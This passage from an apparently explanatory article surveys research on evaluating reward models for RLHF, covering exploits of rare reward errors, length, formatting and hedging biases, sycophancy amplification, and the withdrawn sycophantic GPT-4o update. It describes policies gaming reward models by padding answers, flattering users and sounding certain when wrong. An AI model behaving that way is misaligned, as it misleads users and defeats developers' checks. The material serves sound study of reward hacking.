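$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

which can be made arbitrarily small under heavy tails by choosing t large enough. The policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, so if the high scores come from errors, its true quality barely improves.

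If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true quality of the best policy instead rises without limit as the developer weakens the penalty, provided that quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. This is similar to the case of normal noise.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normally distributed. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

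This is reassuring about extreme scores, but not about exploits in general. A sample of 16,000 texts could easily miss anything rarer than about one in 5,000. The exploits in the example also don't need extreme scores, only higher scores than the other responses. They break the assumption of independence because the reward model's errors are large where quality is low. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

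Other penalties can rule out the extreme case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses a Rényi penalty, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more severely than KL does. At a fixed budget, this penalty keeps the average score bounded even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. That limits how far the score can be inflated, but does not guarantee good responses.

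### Which errors affect training?

Best-of-n finds rare exploits because it always takes the top score. Reinforcement learning reacts to them differently. In the simplest version of the theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, training changes the log-probability of a response y, up to a constant shared by all responses, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. The effect of an error therefore depends on how likely the response is and on whether its score is above or below average.

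If the policy almost never produces a response, a wrong score for it has little effect. The paper proves that such errors barely change the trained policy if the responses are improbable enough at the start of training, though they must be more improbable if training is longer. An exploit rate of 0.5% probably isn't low enough. A PPO run with 256,000 responses, like InstructGPT's, would produce about 1,280 exploits even if they never became more common. The same run would probably never produce an exploit that appears once in a million responses.

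Errors among below-average responses are also mostly harmless. If a reward model confuses bad responses with terrible ones but scores both below average, training still makes both less likely. Another reward model with the same accuracy might confuse bad responses with good ones, which would do much more damage.

Some reward errors even help training. If a mediocre response is much more likely than the best one, the policy can spend a long time learning to produce the mediocre response first. The paper simulates this with a reward of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The policy settled on the mediocre response and stalled. With the mediocre response wrongly scored at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. The paper also proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

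The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, but the researchers saw a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each set two constraints, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward scheme usually worked well.

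### A perfect ranking with a weak signal

A reward model can also be a poor guide without making any ranking errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, E_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

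Policy-gradient methods such as PPO compare each response's score with the average and adjust the policy accordingly. Leaving out the KL penalty, the direction of the update is

$$E_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

If all likely responses have nearly the same score, every term is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model scores them −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and another scores them −0.005, 0 and 0.005. Both rank the responses perfectly, but the second model's reward variance is 10,000 times smaller.

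Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average gold reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$c \,\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where c depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy's network. In the example, this minimum time is about 22 times longer for the second reward model. The theorem covers any language model that writes one token at a time, but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

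A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others and can rank the rest wrongly. The proof requires a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible response, which no real language model has. It also shows only that such reward models exist, not that preference data would produce them.

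To test the idea on language models, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixes of preference pairs. Some pairs contained responses from the policy, Pythia 2.8B, and the rest contained responses from UltraFeedback. An existing reward model supplied the gold labels. The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

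| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

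They then trained the policy with each reward model for six passes over the prompts, using RLOO, an alternative to PPO that takes less compute. The compressed gold scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the learned reward models stopped raising the gold reward sooner and could lower it.

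After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The reported rank correlations imply that these figures come from only six reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a reward model that ranks responses perfectly but gives a weak signal. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, which suggests that both matter.

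A developer can correct some kinds of low variance by rescaling. The GRPO algorithm, for example, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should undo a uniform compression of the scores. Rescaling can't help when the true differences between responses are smaller than the reward model's errors, because it enlarges both equally.

Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Imagine two reward models that each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. Each will work well only for a policy that sometimes writes the response it scores highly. Similarly, when Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, the reward model that increased gold reward the most differed between policies. High variance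 was not enough by itself. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy also raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for gold reward to rise accordingly.

None of this applies to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. This could help explain why some reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments did well in best-of-16 but poorly in PPO.

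### Does low error guarantee a good policy?

Accuracy could still be enough of a safeguard if a low enough error ruled out bad results. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) examined this. They define a reward model's error as the absolute difference between learned and true reward, as a share of the true reward's range. They measure a policy's result by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

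Any distribution that covers every possible response is safe if ε is small enough. For one prompt and one response, their condition is roughly

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \min_y D(y)$$

where D(y) is the probability of response y in the data. For language models this condition is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

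For any fixed ε, the condition for the opposite result is easier to meet. The data distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only responses whose total probability in the data is below ε. A reward model can give those responses the top score and be correct everywhere else. Its average error stays below ε because the responses are rare, but the policy that maximises its score produces only those responses. The exploits in the earlier example fit this pattern, with a total probability of 0.5%.

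Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no responses in common, every data distribution is unsafe. With ε at 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough, because any distribution must give at least one of them a probability of 1% or less. One style that Fluri and colleagues describe is a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji.

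Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting policy does not remove the problem, but the bad responses must then be even rarer, because the reward model has to overvalue them by more to outweigh the penalty. For standard RLHF with a KL penalty, the researchers prove that data from the starting policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that this policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. Language models almost certainly meet this condition.

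But the theorem is weaker evidence about real training than it may seem. It shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. It also assumes that the policy fully maximises the penalised score, whereas a real training run is short and never tries most improbable responses. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

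The practical risk therefore comes from responses that are rare in the preference data but that an optimiser can still reach. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained two language models to search for such responses. One learned to write responses that kept disagreement among a group of preference models low, and the other learned to write alternatives that maximised it. On new prompts, the trained pair more often produced comparisons with both strong disagreement and a wrong prediction, as judged by a synthetic gold standard. The experiments were small, and neither model was trained to raise a reward model's score, so a policy trained to do that might expose different errors.

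## Can a reward model agree with raters and still reward the wrong things?

It can, because held-out labels come from the same process as training labels. If raters favour long or flattering answers, a reward model that learns to favour them too will be marked correct. Even when raters judge well, the better answers in the data may tend to share a superficial feature, such as bullet points, and a model that rewards that feature will usually agree with the raters. In either case, a policy may be able to raise its score without improving its answers.

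### How a cue passes the test

Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A reward model that looks only at length is then 60% accurate on held-out pairs. Length also helps a model that judges content. Suppose that content alone gives 70% accuracy, and that the two kinds of evidence are normally distributed and independent once we know which response won. The best combination of the two has an accuracy of

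$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.524^2 + 0.253^2}\right) \approx 72\%$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, and 0.524 and 0.253 are the points at which it equals 70% and 60%. A developer who chooses between reward models by held-out accuracy will therefore pick the one that uses length.

If the length gap between two responses has a standard deviation of 100 words, this model adds about 0.51 to the score for every extra 100 words. If a policy learns to add 300 words of padding to every answer, its scores rise by 1.52, the same increase it would get from improving the content by 1.4 standard deviations. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that 82% of raters would prefer the padded version of an answer to the original. The reward model's held-out accuracy is still 72%, because the test pairs haven't changed. Unlike the rare exploits in the previous section, padding can be used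 on every prompt.

How easily a developer could discover the problem depends on why the longer responses won. If raters cared only about substance, and longer responses usually had more of it, new labels on padded answers would expose the error, because padding adds length without substance. But if length itself sways raters, they will tend to choose the padded answers too, and new labels from the same people will hide part of the error. Collecting more votes per pair doesn't help, because a shared bias doesn't average out as random disagreement does.

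### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found something close to this example in practice. They trained reward models on three datasets: human choices between long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). They then used PPO to train policies against those reward models.

On WebGPT, PPO lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the learned reward models.

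| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy after balancing the training pairs by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates come from language models that simulate human judges and may themselves favour length. That bias probably doesn't fully explain the win rates, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses won only 48% of the time, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length.

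Balancing the training data lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Another change to training cut the correlation between score and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose to 62.5%. Two reward models can therefore be a point apart in accuracy and differ greatly in how much they depend on length.

Later reward models vary in how much their accuracy depends on length and style. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) report that the reward model FsfairX was right in 95.1% of RewardBench pairs where the better response was longer, but in 77.9% where it was shorter. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, had almost no such gap on RewardBench. But on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies style, its accuracy was 92.8% when the better response had the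 more elaborate style and 52.4% when it had the plainer one.

Overall accuracy can stay the same even when a bias reverses direction. Shinoda and colleagues also tested an existing correction that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts it. With this correction, FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 88% to 60% where the better response was more elaborate, and rose from 50% to 80% where it was plainer. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

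Some developers have overcorrected for length in training as well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The right answers averaged 171 words in one version and 477 in another. An older model performed at chance when the right answer was concise but usually chose correctly when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers than with the concise ones, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

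The same five models were also biased against answers that expressed doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, so a policy can earn more reward by sounding certain when it is wrong. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing the corresponding directions from the models' internal representations. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not change significantly, so the benchmark would not have revealed the improvement.

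*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's bias towards one cue can shift the policy towards another, because reward models rely on several correlated cues. It also cites evidence that responses are longer under rubric-based training, where most of the criteria reward a response for including something.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate five such cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, GPT-4o rewrote responses to 100 queries to add more of it. The team then rewrote those responses to remove the cue, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the judgments of four reward models and three language models with the majority vote.

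The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed in about 15% of cases for list formatting but in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Some disagreement is unavoidable because three votes on two similar responses can easily go either way, but that randomness can't explain why the reward models chose vague and jargon-filled responses much more often than people did.

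The training data was probably part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models turned that small imbalance into a strong preference. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models with extra pairs in which the biased response lost, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed.

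### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed which features of a response predicted people's choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful responses.

A slight lean towards agreement can have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the policy that exactly maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a false belief scores δ more than every response that corrects it. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, the trained policy agrees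 with probability p′, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Suppose 62% of raters prefer the agreeing response, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. With β = 0.25, a policy that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 65% of the time afterward. A reward model that always scores the agreeing response higher gets 62% accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind, which is the highest possible.

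Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

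The reward models therefore scored the correcting answer higher on most questions. The experiment also doesn't prove that biased raters caused the gaps, since a reward model may be unable to tell which answer is true. The researchers suspect that bias is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, it would matter for data such as Chatbot Arena votes.

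The size of the effect also varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and Community Alignment. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the claim that training on preference data always teaches flattery.

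### Social stereotypes

A general benchmark can also miss a reward model's social biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, 24 of which had published scores on the original RewardBench. One test, StereoSet, offers two continuations of a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured how often each model scored the contradicting continuation higher.

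Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model chose the anti-stereotypical continuation in 36% of gender pairs and 42% of profession pairs, but in 57% of race pairs and 60% of religion pairs. These opposite biases nearly cancelled out, so the overall figure of 49% looks neutral.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between RewardBench scores and several measures. Eleven of the 24 models are policies trained with DPO and scored as implicit reward models, so the last column leaves them out.

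| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral and ethical choices | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding stereotypes overall | 0.14 | 0.74 |

Racial and religious stereotyping thus falls as benchmark rank rises, but gender stereotyping does not. For occupational stereotypes, the correlation among dedicated reward models was 0.51, which could be due to chance with only 13 models. On WinoGender, a second test that changes only the pronoun in a sentence, the size of a model's gender bias had almost no correlation with its RewardBench score (−0.09).

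Even the favourable correlations may have little to do with accuracy. They disappear among models built on the same family of base models, so a developer's choice of base model may matter more than the reward model's benchmark rank. The two gender tests also give different results. ArmoRM had almost no preference between male and female pronouns, but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. They did not train policies with any of these models, so the effect on finished systems is unknown.

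### Right labels for the wrong reasons

With a generative reward model, researchers can also check whether the written explanation is sound. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *R-Align* after two judges with similar accuracy had opposite effects in training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were within a point of each other in accuracy on three benchmarks, but a Qwen3-8B policy collapsed when trained with RRM-32B and improved when trained with Qwen3-14B.

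Their method compares a judge's explanation with a reference explanation. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference by combining the comments of human annotators. For RewardBench 2 and the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations, which came without comments, it received the correct label and wrote a justification. Gemini then checked each judge's explanation in three steps:

1. It identified the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error.
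2. It looked for those factors in the judge's explanation. Vague statements, such as that one answer is more detailed, did not count.
3. It marked the explanation as sound or unsound.

In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the better response is the more empathetic one. A judge that picks this response because it has a bulleted list chooses the right label for an unsound reason.

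The reason-checked score is L(1 − S), where L is label accuracy and S is the share of correct labels with unsound reasons. RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of its correct labels had unsound reasons, so its reason-checked score was 30.6%.

Lai and colleagues also trained new judges, rewarding some for correct labels alone and others only when both the label and the reason were correct. They then used the judges to train policies with PPO and averaged each policy's scores on eight public tests. The starting policy averaged 53.9.

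| Judge | Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Reason-checked score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
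| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | Collapsed |

Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the policies' results at 0.37, while the reason-checked score correlated at 0.95. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

Much of it comes from RRM-32B, which had the third-highest label accuracy but trained the worst policy. Without that judge, the correlations calculated from the table are 0.81 and 0.90, and six judges are far too few to distinguish between them. Even with all seven judges, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.37 correlation runs from about −0.53 to 0.88. The accuracies also span less than four points, which tends to weaken any correlation.

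The measure depends heavily on Gemini, which both wrote the references and checked explanations against them. Gemini's own explanations scored highest, which might reflect good judgement or just similarity to its own references. People largely agreed with Gemini's verdicts (an F1 score of 0.90), but they checked only 53 examples, all from one judge and one benchmark. A judge may also have a valid reason that the reference omits, or give an explanation that didn't affect its choice.

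The comparison between training methods is better evidence than the correlation. At both sizes, the policy scored at least two points higher when its judge had been rewarded for sound reasons than when its judge had been rewarded for labels alone, even though the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 differed by less than a point.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared models' reasons with those written by human annotators. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response because the words "Under 100 Characters" appeared in its heading, but it never checked the length, as the larger o3 did. The two models had similar label accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched people's almost 50% less often.

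Training a judge on labels alone lowered the share of human reasons it recovered from 25% to 21%, while training it on reasons as well raised the share to 37%. The policy scored 69.1 on a creative writing test with the judge trained on both, compared with 62.0 with the label-only judge. Using a different model to match the reasons barely changed the measurements, which reduces one concern about relying on a single model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also found that judges on HelpSteer3 often chose the correct label but gave a flawed critique, at rates from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a small specialised judge.

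### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the update as overly flattering and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

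The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early review, OpenAI assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

Before launch, offline evaluations were positive, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the user results. It later said this was the wrong decision.

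Users' approval was thus part of both the training signal and the test, so a bias they shared could go unnoticed. But OpenAI did not publish the held-out accuracy of any reward model, or say whether it had trained one on the thumbs ratings, so the case illustrates the problem without showing how large it is. OpenAI also released several changes together, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the new signal.

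### Isn't approval the point?

One reply is that a model trained on preferences is supposed to learn what people like. OpenAI lists whether users like a response among the things its rewards should capture, along with correctness and safety. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. Reducing length bias can also do harm. In a study cited by *Reward Bias Substitution*, two ways of doing so more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

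The reply is convincing for matters of taste. People often find lists easier to read, and the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mostly agreed with people about when lists help. They also chose flattering responses about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), whereas the language models acting as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Training a reward model to penalize all agreement with users would make it a worse guide to what users want, and often to what is true.

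Agreement with raters is much weaker evidence that a reward model rewards the right things when the raters would change their minds if they knew more. A user who approves of an answer that confirms a false belief usually doesn't know that the belief is false. The label records only the approval, so agreement with it can't show whether the reward model has learned to reward helpfulness or flattery. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which might capture some of the regret that an immediate rating misses. But a user who never discovers the mistake may stay satisfied, so the developer still needs to check separately whether the answer was true.

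## Which other tests tell us more?

A random split uses the same raters, labelling rules, and sources of prompts and responses for training and testing. Other tests change at least one of these, or use the reward model to select responses or train a policy and then check the results.

| Design | What the developer holds out or changes | Question it answers | What stays hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
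| Rater-disjoint split | All labels from some raters | Has the model learned individual raters' habits? | Habits the whole pool shares | Rater IDs and some lost training data |
| Prompt-disjoint split | All pairs from some prompts or conversations | Does the model rely on familiar text? | Effects of new subjects, policies and raters | Almost none |
| Later-in-time split | The newest batch of labels | Will the model work on the next batch? | Which change caused a drop | Dates for the labels, and less recent training data |
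| Fresh rater pool | The raters, on the same pairs | Would other people agree with the model? | Biases that both pools share | New labels |
| Other datasets | Prompts, responses and labelling rules together | Does accuracy transfer? | Which change caused a drop | Computing time only |
| Fresh labels on on-policy responses | The responses | Can the model rank what the policy writes now? | Errors the policy has not yet found | New labels each time |
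| Controlled edits | One feature of a prompt or response | Does the score depend on the right things? | Flaws nobody thought to test | Low, or moderate if people write the edits |
| Best-of-n curve | How strongly the developer selects for high scores | When do higher scores stop meaning better responses? | Very rare exploits and the effects of training | Many responses per prompt, plus some labels |
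| Independent second reward model | The data and model behind the score | Is the policy exploiting errors specific to the first model? | Errors that both models share | A second reward model and data to train it |
| Small training runs | The policy | Does the reward model train a better policy? | Problems that appear only in larger or longer runs | The most computing time, plus labels |

For pooled reward models, splitting by rater has lowered accuracy by no more than about three percentage points, while changing the dataset has often lowered it much more. Most developers therefore have more to learn about how their model handles unfamiliar text, and controlled edits are an easy way to start testing that.

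### Edits that should change the score

Two responses in a held-out pair usually differ in many ways, so a correct choice doesn't show which difference affected the reward model's scores. With a controlled edit, the developer changes one feature and knows in advance how that should affect the ranking.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an early test of this kind from 2020. OpenAI had raters make small improvements to summaries of Reddit posts, then asked other people to choose between the original and edited versions. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and one with 1.3 billion did so 79.4% of the time.

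The larger model came close to people on this measure, but it was biased against shorter summaries. When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so this bias had little effect on the overall figure.

OpenAI also made edits that should lower the score. When the edit swapped the roles of the people in the story, the larger model scored the original summary higher in 97.2% of cases. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Developers can use results like these to see what to fix, but only for flaws that someone thought to test.

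### Edits that should change nothing

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing text, adding typos or quotation marks, and renaming variables in code. They tested ten leading reward models, and accuracy fell for both conventional and generative ones, sometimes to below 50%.

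One alteration exposed a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct solution always put its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gave it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the reward models' apparent skill at mathematics had come from recognising the format. A random split of such data would not reveal this, because the format would identify the correct solution in both the training and the held-out pairs.

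They then trained a more robust reward model on HelpSteer2 by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of response y, and α is the strength of the penalty, normally set to 10. The second term is small when a response and its paraphrase get similar scores.

| RewardBench category | Standard model, original pairs | Standard model, altered pairs | Robust model, original pairs | Robust model, altered pairs |
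|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The robust model was less accurate on the original pairs in every category, so a developer choosing by ordinary accuracy would have rejected it. But it gave better results when the team used it for best-of-64 selection and when they trained a policy on the selected responses. Llama 3 70B, used as the judge, picked its results over the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had also generated the training paraphrases, so its judgements may have been biased towards the robust model's choices.

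The drops in accuracy on altered pairs depend heavily on which edits go into the average. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. Some of the other edits were designed to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. Developers should therefore report results for each edit separately. They also shouldn't assume that accuracy on reworded text predicts training results better, since Wen and colleagues found the opposite for PPO.

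### Testing whether a drop is real

A small drop in accuracy after an edit may be due to chance, and an edit can weaken a model's judgement without reversing any choices. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by tracking confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response. Suppose translating the two answers to the earlier triangle question narrows the score gap from 1.2 to 0.4. Confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.60, but the pair still counts as correct.

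For each pair i, let dᵢ be the fall in confidence. The effect size is the average fall divided by its standard deviation:

$$\hat e = \frac{\bar d}{\mathrm{sd}(d)}$$

To test whether the result could be due to chance, the method gives each dᵢ a random sign and recalculates the test statistic, repeating this many times. If the edit had no systematic effect, falls and rises in confidence would be equally likely, so the random signs would often produce a statistic as large as the real one. If k of B repetitions produce a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

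Zang and colleagues applied ten kinds of edit to 26 reward models. This gave 260 tests for each kind of task, and about 13 of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. They therefore used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly lowered confidence for 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Adding spaces around punctuation in the prompt affected only three. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code.

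A statistically significant drop may not matter, because a large enough test will detect a trivial one. The method therefore also requires the effect size to exceed a margin, but the developer has to choose that margin. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores, so rescaling them can change the result.

To see whether the audit predicts training results, the team chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies with each reward model, one in normal conditions and one with edited prompts and responses, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The policy trained with edits tended to win less often when the reward model's measured risk was higher (Spearman correlation −0.881).

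This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The team tested only ten models and chose them from the two extremes, which tends to strengthen a correlation. They also used those ten models to set the margin, and trained the policies on the same dataset they had used for the audit. The win rate measures how well training withstands the edits, so a developer can't learn from it which reward model trains the best policy in normal conditions.

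### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A reward model can do well on many benchmarks by favouring one style everywhere. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a test in which this doesn't work. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each making a different response the best choice. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

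A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50% of pairs right, whichever style it favoured, and would pick the best of the four 25% of the time. Among 24 model configurations, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest pair accuracy, at 69.97%. A much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once picked the best one most often, 49.27% of the time.

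These two models were almost equally accurate but differed in consistency, which is how often all three versions of a prompt produced the same ranking. The Skywork model was consistent 57.95% of the time and the larger model only 16.34%. Consistency is not enough by itself, since a model that ignores the prompt would score 100%.

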